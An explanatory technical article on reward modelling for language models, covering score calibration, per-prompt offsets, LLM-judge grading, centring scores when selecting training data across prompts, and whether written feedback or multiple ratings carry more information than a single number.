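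One test in the WildReward paper measures calibration, meaning how closely confidence matches accuracy. It converts the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt into a confidence with σ(a × gap + b), where a and b are chosen on half of the test pairs. On the other half, WildReward's confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.76 percentage points on average, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM. The gap is therefore a good guide to when to trust the model's choice between two responses. But an offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out of the gap, so the test doesn't show whether a 3 means the same on two different prompts.

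Another test does compare responses across prompts. The researchers collected 948 responses, some well received by users and some badly received, from conversations kept out of training. They measured how often a randomly chosen well-received response outscored a randomly chosen badly received one, regardless of their prompts. WildReward did clearly better than several conventional reward models trained on preference pairs.

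The test addresses the right question but favours WildReward. Its labels came from the same pipeline as WildReward's training data, with the same language model reading the same kind of conversation. Two of the researchers checked the negative labels and removed complaints that reflected personal taste, but WildReward was still the only model in the comparison that had been trained on this exact task. A model could also do well by learning which requests usually lead to complaints, without judging the responses. Human ratings of responses from a different source would make a fairer test.

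### A limited range is not an anchor

It is tempting to think that a model confined to whole-number ratings must learn what each rating means. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability to every rating on such a scale. It learns from comparisons, using this rule:

P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ P(chosen scores s) × P(rejected scores below s)

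The sum runs over all ratings s. If the model puts all its probability on 9 for one limerick and 8 for another, the formula gives the first a 100% chance of winning. It does the same for ratings of 3 and 2. The loss is zero either way, so the comparisons still don't determine how high the scores should be. Training also tends to push preferred responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, even when both are excellent or both are dreadful.

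The method therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", and ties each label to part of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 9, "bad" might cover 1 to 3. Training would then push the score of a bad limerick that beats a worse one towards 3 instead of 9. Only some of the training pairs need these labels, which limits the labelling work. At each of four model sizes, adding the labels changed the average result on four benchmarks by less than 1 point. Those benchmarks test choices between responses to the same prompt, where the labels should make little difference.

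### Comparing responses to different prompts

Developers can also fix the offsets with comparisons, as long as some of them cross from one prompt to another. If response y₁ answers prompt x₁ and response y₂ answers prompt x₂, the gap between their scores is

r(x₁, y₁) + c(x₁) − r(x₂, y₂) − c(x₂)

The two constants no longer cancel, so a wrong difference between them leads to wrong predictions. For example, the two imaginary reward models fitted the same labels for explanations and limericks equally well. Model 1 scored the best explanation 2 and the best limerick 0, so it predicts that 88% of annotators would prefer the explanation. Model 2 scored them 2 and 4, so it predicts that only 12% would. Asking a hundred annotators would show which model is right.

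Each comparison of this kind links two prompts. Connecting all the prompts in a dataset of 80,000 takes at least 79,999 links, and then a single constant remains undetermined for the whole model instead of one for each prompt. One label per link would be far too few if each offset had to be estimated separately. Even if 100 annotators labelled the same link and split 88–12, the estimated difference between the two offsets would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. The errors accumulate along a chain, so for two prompts 100 links apart the standard error would be about 3 points. A neural network needs fewer labels than this suggests, because it can apply what it learns about one limerick prompt to others.

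Linked scores can be compared with each other, but they have no natural zero because of the remaining constant. To turn them into grades, the developer has to choose anchors, for example by giving a particular barely acceptable response a 5 and a particular excellent one a 10.

Sun and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry network recovers the true scores up to an additive constant if it is trained on enough comparisons and the true scores vary smoothly. Their theory allows any two responses to be compared, even if they answer different prompts, so it doesn't rule out a different constant for each prompt when every comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

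They argue for cross-prompt comparisons mainly on the grounds that the labels are more accurate. Two responses that a language model gives to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make many mistakes when comparing them. In one of their calculations, the quality of the responses to each prompt follows a bell curve, and annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality also varies between prompts, with three times the variance found within a prompt, comparing responses to randomly chosen prompts raises the share of correct labels to 77.8%, simply because the differences in quality are larger.

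The experiments used 40,000 comparisons on each of two Anthropic datasets, with responses from six language models. Each reward model was then used to pick the best of 500 responses to new prompts. The reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses. Their advantage was largest over models trained on pairs of nearly equal responses to the same prompt, since such pairs often provided no useful training signal. It mostly disappeared when the same-prompt pairs consisted of the best and worst of ten responses. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in quality as the deliberately similar ones, so ordinary preference data may well have the same problem.

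However, the labels came from existing reward models, with random errors added, rather than from people. A reward model scores every response, so it can compare a limerick with a scientific explanation as easily as it compares two limericks, but any arbitrary offsets in its scores carry over into the labels. Human annotators would need a rule for comparing responses to different prompts, such as "prefer the response that does more of what its own prompt asked". Without one, they might simply favour scientific explanations over limericks.

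The best-of-500 test also measures only the ranking within each prompt. It shows that labels from different prompts can teach a reward model to rank responses to the same prompt, but not that the resulting scores are comparable across prompts.

### Asking a judge for a grade

The easiest way to get scores from 0 to 10 is to ask an LLM judge, which needs no training data. The judge sees one response at a time, so it has to give each one an absolute score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested how well such scores work when a developer uses them to choose between responses.

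The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses of similar quality from two Llama models, and each response had a reference score between 0 and 1. GPT-5 graded each response from 0 to 100. The correlation between grades and reference scores was 0.47 over all responses, but it fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both.

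Most of the agreement between the judge's grades and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. These differences made up 74% of the variance of the judge's grades and 81% of the variance of the reference scores. Together with the two correlations, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompt averages. So the judge was better at identifying which prompts had received good responses than at picking the best response to a given prompt. A reward model trained on comparisons does nearly the opposite, ranking responses to the same prompt better than it compares responses to different prompts.

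Landesberg measures the practical value of the grades by recovery:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is an average reference score. Recovery is 0% for a judge that does no better than chance and 100% for one that always finds the best response. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

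Five other judges graded the responses to a sample of 500 of these prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the correlation within prompts for every judge, but the judges differed too much for GPT-5's weak result to be generalised to the others. The results also depend on which responses are scored. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt in the main experiment, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery rose to 67.2%, although it had become no better at separating similar responses.

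### Grades that bunch together

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available grades, roughly as many as if it had graded in steps of 5. As a result, it gave the same grade to both responses in 67% of the pairs from the same prompt, while the reference scores were tied in only 16%. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the highest grade, so the final choice was partly random.

Bunching is worst near the top of a scale. If a judge gives 9 out of 10 to any competent response, it has only one grade left for everything better, so a good response and an outstanding one can easily get the same grade. Offering more grades doesn't help if the judge leaves most of them unused, as GPT-5 did when it had 101 to choose from.

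Landesberg rounded the grades to 20 steps to test whether coarse grades caused the problem. The results did not change, and Landesberg concluded that coarseness is not the whole explanation. But the grades already took only about 20 values, so the rounding could hardly have made a difference.

Direct comparison provides better evidence. The same judge compared 7,000 pairs of responses and either chose the better one or declared a tie. The share of ties fell from 59.8% with separate grades to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The separate grades had tied in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. In direct comparison, the judge chose a response in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. It could evidently detect many differences that its grades didn't reflect.

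Those 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones, in which one response was deliberately unhelpful, and choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four. A stricter test compared each of four responses with every other, which takes six comparisons instead of four grades. Comparison did worse than grading in this test. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with grades and 12.3% with comparisons on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's was 79.8% with grades and 68.6% with comparisons on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used about twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and recovery clearly depends heavily on the test, since GPT-5's was only 21.0% in the main experiment.

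Asking only which of two responses is better brings back the prompt offset, which is a more basic drawback for a developer who wants grades with a fixed meaning.

### Averaging the judge's possible grades

A judge's single grade doesn't show how close the judge was to giving a different one, but the probabilities it computes for the possible grades do. Suppose a judge gives one response a 30% chance of a 7, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 9. For another response, the chances are 10%, 60% and 30%. The most likely grade is 8 for both, but the averages weighted by probability, which are still on the scale from 0 to 10, are 7.8 and 8.2.

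If a service doesn't reveal these probabilities, a developer can estimate the average by asking for several grades. Landesberg averaged five grades per response on 500 prompts, and the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose much less, from 48.4% to 51.4%. Many of the tied responses probably differed in ways the judge could barely detect, and averages of five grades can also differ by chance, which breaks ties at random.

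Grading each of four responses five times takes 20 requests per prompt. Another version requested more grades only when the top two responses had close scores. In a simulation on the same data, it achieved 87% of the improvement with 7.7 requests per prompt.

### What a "7" stands for

Averaging makes grades finer but doesn't define them. If the instructions only ask for a grade from 0 to 10, each judge has to decide whether 7 means "average", "good" or "barely acceptable". Descriptions take over part of that decision. For example:

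- 10: does everything the prompt asks and contains no errors
- 7: correct, but misses a minor request
- 4: contains an error that would mislead the reader
- 0: doesn't address the prompt

The descriptions refer to properties that a reader can check in the response. They also settle how to weigh one quality against another. For example, a beautifully written answer with a misleading error can't get more than a 4. The descriptions can also state which standard applies across prompts. Under this list, a simple sum and a hard proof both get a 10 if complete and correct.

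Descriptions still leave room for disagreement. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference had detailed written guidelines, which put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. The guidelines also explained when to call a response "slightly better" or "much better". On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators' raw comparisons scored 0.489. Agreement reached 0.878 only after the researchers removed outlying judgements and unclear cases. People can disagree about whether a request is minor or the main point, and so can model judges.

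The same grade can mean different things from two judges, even when both read the same descriptions. One judge may be stricter, and standardising each judge's grades removes that difference. But the judges may also be unequally reliable, and a high grade from a less reliable judge is weaker evidence that the response is good. When a grade is one standard deviation above the judge's own average, the best straight-line prediction of the response's reference score, based on the overall correlations in the table, is 0.87 standard deviations above average for GPT-5.2 but only 0.31 for Llama 3.3.

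A developer can check what a grade means by collecting reference scores for some of the graded responses. For each judge, Landesberg fitted a curve that converts a grade into the average reference score of responses with that grade, and never converts a higher grade into a lower score. A 7 from a strict judge and an 8 from a lenient one might then both become 0.7. The curves increased the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because responses with the same grade stay tied.

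The curve must be refitted whenever the judge or its instructions change. It also describes only the average over the prompts used to fit it. If a judge is lenient with poems and strict with proofs, a single curve corrects both in the same way, and a 7 for a poem will still indicate lower quality than a 7 for a proof.

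## Which scores choose the best responses from many prompts?

Developers often build training data by pooling responses to thousands of prompts and keeping the ones with the highest scores. Benchmarks such as RewardBench can't show which reward model is best for this, because they only compare responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to test this selection directly. They take a pool of responses that people have already rated, keep the 30% that a reward model scores highest, and average the human ratings of those responses. They separately report accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt, since a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

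### A pool of six responses

A developer might want to keep three of the six responses from the earlier example, which had three explanations of the blue sky and three limericks. The table shows the raw scores, the scores after subtracting each prompt's mean, and two hypothetical sets of human ratings.

| | Sky, A | Sky, B | Sky, C | Limerick, A | Limerick, B | Limerick, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
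| Raw score | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −8 |
| Centred score | 4.67 | −1.33 | −3.33 | 3.67 | 1.67 | −5.33 |
| Ratings, case 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ratings, case 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In both cases, the reward model ranks the responses to each prompt as people do, so its within-prompt accuracy is 100%. Selecting by raw score keeps the three explanations, while selecting by centred score keeps one explanation and two limericks.

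In case 1, the raw selection has an average rating of 3 and the centred selection 2.33, because the explanations really are better. In case 2, the raw selection averages 2.33 and the centred selection 3.67, because the explanations get their high scores from an offset unrelated to quality. The scores are the same in both cases, so we need the ratings to tell whether centring helps.

The change in average rating has a simple formula:

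change = share of kept responses replaced × (average rating of newcomers − average rating of those they replace)

In case 1, centring replaces two of the three responses. The new responses average 1.5 and the ones they replace average 2.5, so the average of all three changes by ⅔ × (1.5 − 2.5) = −0.67. Centring never changes the order within a prompt, so the whole loss comes from taking too many responses from the wrong prompt.

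### Scores vary between prompts more than ratings do

The main test uses 378 prompts from HelpSteer with four responses each, and keeps 454 (30%) of the 1,512 responses. A random selection would have an average helpfulness of 2.83 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a perfect one would reach 3.73. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski focused on six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings.

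They first measured what share of the variance in each model's scores comes from differences between prompts. A share of 0 means that all prompts have the same average score, and a share of 1 means that all responses to a prompt get the same score. The estimate corrects for chance, so it can fall slightly below zero. They also tested two LLM judges from Anthropic, using the average of ten grades for each response.

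| Source of scores | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Six reward models | 0.34 to 0.64 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Response length explains little of this. Removing its effect lowered the six models' shares on HelpSteer2 by at most 0.05.

The human ratings may account for part of the gap. Only one annotator rated each HelpSteer response, and random errors in the ratings make the human share look smaller. Correcting for these errors gives a share between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of the annotators, and the upper part of that range overlaps with the reward models' shares. On HelpSteer2, the same correction leaves the share near zero. But its annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which may have led them to compare the responses with each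 other instead of applying the same standard across prompts.

### Centring made the selections worse

If most of the variation in scores between prompts were arbitrary, removing it should improve the selection. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve reference responses to each prompt with two small language models and subtracted the references' mean score from each candidate's score. The table shows the average helpfulness of the 454 responses that each model selected.

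| Reward model | Learned from | Raw | Centred | Change | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Comparisons | 3.27 | 2.94 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Comparisons | 3.24 | 2.98 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 3.20 | 3.06 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | −0.07 | 23% |

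Centring lowered the quality of every selection. Skywork V2's selection lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection, and DPA's lost about a seventh. The responses that centring added had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the responses they replaced. Centring chose fewer responses from the prompts with the best-rated candidates and more from those with the worst-rated.

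A centred score measures only how far a response beats the references for its prompt, so an excellent response to an easy prompt can score lower than a mediocre response to a hard one.

Partial centring didn't help either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried subtracting only a fraction of the reference mean, choosing the fraction on one half of the prompts and testing it on the other. The best fraction was zero for five of the six models. For Tulu 3 it was zero on one half and 0.1 on the other.

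The responses selected by the two Claude judges were also worse after centring, by 0.10 points for Sonnet and 0.22 for Haiku. Those selected by WildReward, which Peng and colleagues trained on users' reactions, were worse by 0.17.

Two further tests replaced the helpfulness ratings with other measures of quality. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, centring lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, judged by how many key facts they contained, five of the six models did worse with centring and ArmoRM stayed about the same.

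Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centred each response in HelpSteer2 on the other response to its prompt. The average rating of the kept responses fell by 0.01 to 0.24 points, even though HelpSteer2 seems ideal for centring because its average ratings hardly differ between prompts. Centring did reduce the share of kept responses rated lower than their partner, from 21–27% to 10–18%. But with two responses per prompt, the centred score depends only on the gap between them, so two excellent responses both score near zero and the filter tends to discard both.

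### Why an arbitrary offset can be informative

These results seem paradoxical. Three of the six reward models were trained on comparisons, which do not determine the offset. Yet two of those three, the Skywork models, lost the most when centring removed their offsets.

But an undetermined offset isn't necessarily random, because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. If training lowers the scores of answers with factual errors, four answers to a hard question that each contain such errors will all score low, even though no annotator compared them with answers to an easier question.

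*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) found that the average score for a prompt is fairly predictable. The researchers took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the scores. They then fitted a linear formula to predict this average from the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text. For one reward model trained on comparisons, the formula explained 46 to 59% of the variation in average scores on new prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses.

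They suggest two explanations, which they describe as speculation. Preference datasets contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a network may generalise better if it uses one scale for all prompts. Some responses, such as refusals, may also lose comparisons whatever the prompt, which would give the scores for different prompts a common low point.

A predictable offset isn't necessarily useful, though. For example, adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt that begins with a vowel would create a perfectly predictable offset unrelated to quality. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used their predictions to choose which language model should answer each prompt, with good results. Those results don't show whether the offset is useful, because the choice compares models on the same prompt, so the offset cancels.

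Poolwise provides the missing evidence by comparing scores with human ratings. Besides the centring results, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that among HelpSteer responses with the same rating, scores tended to be higher when the other responses to the same prompt had higher ratings. The raw score therefore contains some information about how good the responses to a prompt are in general.

Differences in scores between prompts also contain errors. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, all 17 released reward models tested gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings showed no clear difference. A filter based on these scores would discard too many responses to long prompts. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), which presents a method for generating new training prompts, reports a similar effect. Each prompt was scored by the lowest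 reward among several responses to it, and a single threshold changed the mix of topics because the scores were distributed differently in each category.

### Training on the average rating of each prompt

Training on ratings sets the level for each prompt because the squared error splits into two parts:

average squared error = variance of the errors within the prompt + (mean score − mean rating)²

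Suppose people rate two responses 4 and 2, and the model predicts 2 and 1. The errors are −2 and −1, so the average squared error is 2.5. The gap between the predictions is too small, which accounts for 0.25 of this, and their mean is 1.5 instead of 3, which accounts for the other 2.25. Adding 1.5 to both predictions would remove the 2.25 without changing their order.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same reward model on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. The first used each prompt's correct mean rating. The second used shuffled means, so each prompt got the mean of a different prompt. The third had no mean term, which leaves the offset unconstrained, as training on comparisons does. They used two model sizes, ran each version five times, and tested on 1,123 new prompts.

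| Size and mean ratings | Within-prompt accuracy | Average rating of kept responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, correct | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| 1.7 billion, shuffled | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| 1.7 billion, omitted | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| 0.6 billion, correct | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| 0.6 billion, shuffled | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| 0.6 billion, omitted | 74.2% | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the version without a mean term ranked responses to the same prompt best, but it selected worse responses than the version with correct means. Random selection would average 2.850, so at the larger size the correct means increased the gain over chance by about 30%. The shuffled version is a control, because if any target for the mean were enough to help, perhaps by keeping the scores in a sensible range, shuffled means should have worked as well as correct ones.

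They repeated the experiment with pairs from HelpSteer2 and added a Bradley-Terry model. At the larger size, the model with correct means selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model did. When picking the best of four responses to one prompt, its lead was only 0.016 points, which could easily be chance. A comparison within prompts would therefore have missed almost all of the difference between the two models. They also had different training settings, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

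This second experiment also shows most clearly that an offset can be useful even when the model was not trained on it. The version without a mean term was trained only on the gaps within pairs, but centring its scores still lowered the average rating of the responses it selected by 0.16 points, about as much as for the version with correct means.

Testing pooled selection matters less when choosing among existing reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared nine models and used half of the prompts to pick one, either by selection quality or by within-prompt accuracy. Picking by selection quality gained 0.04 points on the other half, but the gain disappeared when they excluded the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Still, neither measure can replace the other. Landesberg found the opposite weakness in GPT-5, whose grades distinguished between prompts better than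 between responses to the same prompt.

### Thresholds on new data

A developer who filters data as it arrives can't rank the whole pool, so they have to set a threshold in advance. A threshold set to keep 30% of one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60% of HelpSteer2 for five of the six models, and about 32% for the older Skywork model.

The quality of the accepted responses changed much less than their number. Their average ratings across the six models were 3.17 to 3.38 on the half used to set the threshold and 3.19 to 3.39 on HelpSteer2. This suggests that many more responses passed partly because the HelpSteer2 responses were better, although the two datasets had different annotators and rating procedures. The share of accepted responses rated below 2 also rose, from at most about 3% on the original half to between 3 and 9% on HelpSteer2. A fixed threshold is therefore a poor way to control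 how much data remains, and a developer who cares about the failure rate needs to check it on a sample of the new data.

### Better selections may not mean better training data

The HelpSteer test scores a selection by its average helpfulness rating, and about a quarter of the variation in those ratings is between prompts. Part of the task is therefore to choose prompts that have good responses, and centring removes information about which prompts those are. Someone who wants to train a policy on difficult prompts might prefer the best available response to each one, even if it is mediocre. Selecting by raw scores would tend to discard those prompts.

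Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a preliminary test of which selection produces a better policy. They used DPO to train one 1.7-billion-parameter policy on the 30% of a data pool with the highest raw scores, and another on the 30% with the highest centred scores. The two training sets shared a little under half their data. Two LLM judges found no difference between the resulting policies.

However, both policies won only 50 to 51% of comparisons with the model they started from, so the training had barely improved either. The judges were also unreliable. In one version of the test, one judge gave the same verdict in both response orders on only 22 to 27% of prompts, and the other on only 8 to 12%. The test could easily have missed a real difference between the two selections.

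## What can written feedback say that a single number cannot?

Suppose someone asks whether pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, and an annotator gives two replies the same score of 6 out of 10:

- Rude reply: "Obviously. Water boils at a lower temperature up there, so everything cooks more slowly. They teach this in school."
- Friendly reply: "Great question! Yes, because water boils at a higher temperature up there. Enjoy your trip!"

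The rude reply is accurate, while the friendly one gives a false reason. Written comments would tell them apart:

- On the rude reply: "Correct, but the last sentence is insulting. Delete it."
- On the friendly reply: "Nice tone, but water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, not a higher one."

Each comment identifies a fault, where it is and how to fix it. The two scores show only that neither reply is perfect. If these are the only replies in a group, GRPO gives both an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from them. If the group also contains worse replies, both get the same positive advantage. GRPO applies that advantage to every word in a reply, so training makes the insult and the false statement more likely too.

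Scores can still reveal the faults over many samples. If polite, accurate replies score 9, replies with one fault score 6, and rude, inaccurate replies score 3, then in an equal mix of all four kinds, accurate replies average 7.5 and inaccurate ones 4.5. The averages for polite and rude replies differ by the same amount. But training can reward a polite, accurate reply only after the policy produces one, whereas a single comment describes such a reply in advance.

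Preference labels are just as ambiguous. An annotator may prefer the rude reply because it is accurate, because it contains no flattery, or because it has no exclamation marks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that a reward model has to infer which qualities mattered from patterns across the dataset. If preferred responses are usually detailed, it may reward detail even where it is irrelevant.

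### How much information each signal carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a preference label carries at most 1 bit. An integer score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, and it reaches that maximum only if all 11 scores are equally common. If a judge gives half of all responses a 7 and the other half an 8, each score carries 1 bit.

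Even a short comment can distinguish between many more cases than a grade can. Twenty words chosen freely from a list of 1,000 could carry about 199 bits of information, though the real figure is much lower because most such sequences are gibberish.

Capacity measures how many different messages are possible, whether or not the differences matter. Adding a random 40-digit serial number to a comment adds 133 bits but teaches the policy nothing. The policy also has to understand the comment. "Your argument is circular" helps only if the policy can find where the argument assumes its conclusion.

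Usable information depends on what the learner is trying to predict. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a 2026 survey, measured it on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators compared each pair of responses, scored the strength of their preference and explained it in writing. The researchers trained a simple classifier with and without each signal and measured, in bits, how much the signal improved its predictions. They used a small language model to turn each written explanation into a list of 384 numbers for the classifier.

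When the classifier predicted which response most annotators preferred, one annotator's label provided most of the information, and scores and comments added little. This test favours labels, because the majority preference is computed from them. The target also has only two possible values, so no signal could provide more than 1 bit of information about it.

Comments were much more useful for predicting how strong an annotator's preference was. They added 0.89 bits of information to what the label provided, but none when the researchers shuffled them between annotators. Part of this gain may be the score put into words, since an annotator who writes "much better" has stated the strength of the preference.

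The survey also found that the difference between the comments on two responses points slightly in the same direction as the difference between the responses. The average cosine similarity was 0.07, compared with 0 after shuffling. The researchers take this as a sign that comments point towards improvements. However, comments often repeat words from the response they discuss, which would also produce this similarity.

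### Comments need no common scale, but they have no order

A written comment such as "The last sentence is insulting" means the same thing whether the annotator is strict or lenient. It has no zero point, range or offset that varies by prompt, so it needs no normalisation. Differences between annotators' scales matter only when they describe severity, because one person's "minor error" may be another's "serious error".

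Without a scale, though, comments cannot be sorted. Best-of-n requires deciding whether an insult is worse than a false explanation, and neither comment about the pasta replies settles that. Pooled selection requires the same decision for every pair of faults in the collection. An LLM judge can read the comments and assign grades, which produces an order, but it is then unclear again what a grade of 7 means.

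Comparing responses is another way to rank them. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that reads two responses, writes a critique of both and names the better one. To train a policy with these verdicts, they ran a double-elimination tournament, in which a response drops out after its second defeat. With eight responses, this takes 14 or 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 28. The tournament only ranks responses to the same prompt, so the winner may still be a bad response.

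### Is one number enough?

Some researchers argue that a single number is enough even for very complex goals. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise a reward. For example, a squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. The paper's main example from AI is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence, although nobody rewarded those skills separately.

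Their hypothesis concerns which abilities emerge from pursuing a reward, not whether one number is the best way to give feedback on a text. AlphaZero's reward was exact, whereas a reward model's score is an estimate that a policy can exploit. They do address competing goals, writing that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They also allow the reward to come from something a person says, so a comment can be the source of the number in their framework.

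Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective. They accepted that one number is enough for acquiring knowledge and for imitation, but argued that it is not enough for abilities that involve trade-offs, such as social intelligence. They also argued that a single reward makes unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely.

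One of their arguments is that weighted sums can never select certain compromises. Suppose three replies have these ratings:

| Reply | Accuracy | Politeness | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the weights add up to 1, the balanced reply always scores 4. The reply that excels at the more heavily weighted quality scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced one. This is a good argument against weighted sums, but not against single numbers in general. Scoring each reply by the lower of its two ratings also gives a single number, and the balanced reply then scores highest.

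A stronger objection is their example of a lexicographic order, in which accuracy always comes first and politeness only breaks ties. If both qualities can take any value between 0 and 10, no single score can represent this order. Each level of accuracy would need its own interval of scores to leave room for differences in politeness, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more possible levels of accuracy than fractions.

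If ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the formula 11 × accuracy + politeness ranks every response correctly, with accuracy first. But reinforcement learning maximises the average score across responses. Raising accuracy by 1 point in one response out of 100 adds 0.11 to that average, while raising politeness by 1 point in every response adds 1, so training would favour the gain in politeness.

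Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards are more flexible. A developer who has stored only a single score of 6 can't work out what it would have been if politeness had counted for less. Vamplew and colleagues also cite animals, which respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days. They point out that one reward is a special case of several, whereas Silver and colleagues had defended the single reward as the general case.

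A related claim, the reward hypothesis, is that rewards can represent all goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) specifies the requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. Similarly, in economics, a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet a few conditions. One of these is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

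In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert argues that human preferences meet essentially none of these conditions. They change over time, depend on how a question is framed and are sometimes circular. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can match all three choices. He also points out that preferences have many dimensions, but that alone doesn't violate the theorem's conditions, because a person can care about accuracy, tone and length and still rank every response consistently.

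### One score for people who disagree

Even if every annotator were consistent, a reward model would still have to merge their opinions. Bradley-Terry training treats conflicting labels as noisy measurements of one shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this amounts to using the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

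The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a network that can give each response any score. When the loss is at its minimum, the following holds for every response y:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over alternatives z = Borda score of y

The left side rises whenever r(y) rises, so the response with the higher Borda score must also get the higher reward.

Suppose a prompt asks for a joke about a mayor. The table shows how two groups of annotators rank three responses.

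| | Sharp joke | Mild joke | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by 60% of annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Ranking by 40% of annotators | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Average share of votes against the other two | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Majority votes won | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The reward model ranks the mild joke first, although 60% of annotators prefer the sharp one to everything else. That may be a sensible compromise, but it can also favour bland responses over distinctive ones. Many developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority choice before training, which in this example would put the sharp joke first.

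Near-duplicates can also change the result, even when nobody's preferences change. If the candidates include four almost identical versions of the sharp joke instead of one, each version averages 54% against the alternatives and the mild joke averages 52%, so the sharp joke now wins.

Comments such as "too cruel" and "toothless" would show the developer that annotators disagree about tone, which a single score hides. The developer would still have to decide how to handle the disagreement, and could tell the policy to ask users which tone they prefer or deliberately choose one side.

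### Separate scores for separate qualities

A compromise between a single score and written feedback is to rate each quality separately. The rude reply about pasta might get 9 for accuracy and 3 for politeness, and the friendly one 3 and 9. Both still average 6, but the ratings show what is wrong with each. A developer who decides that accuracy should count for three quarters of the total can recalculate the scores as 7.5 and 4.5 without asking the annotators to rate the replies again. Some methods put the weights in the policy's prompt so that users can change them.

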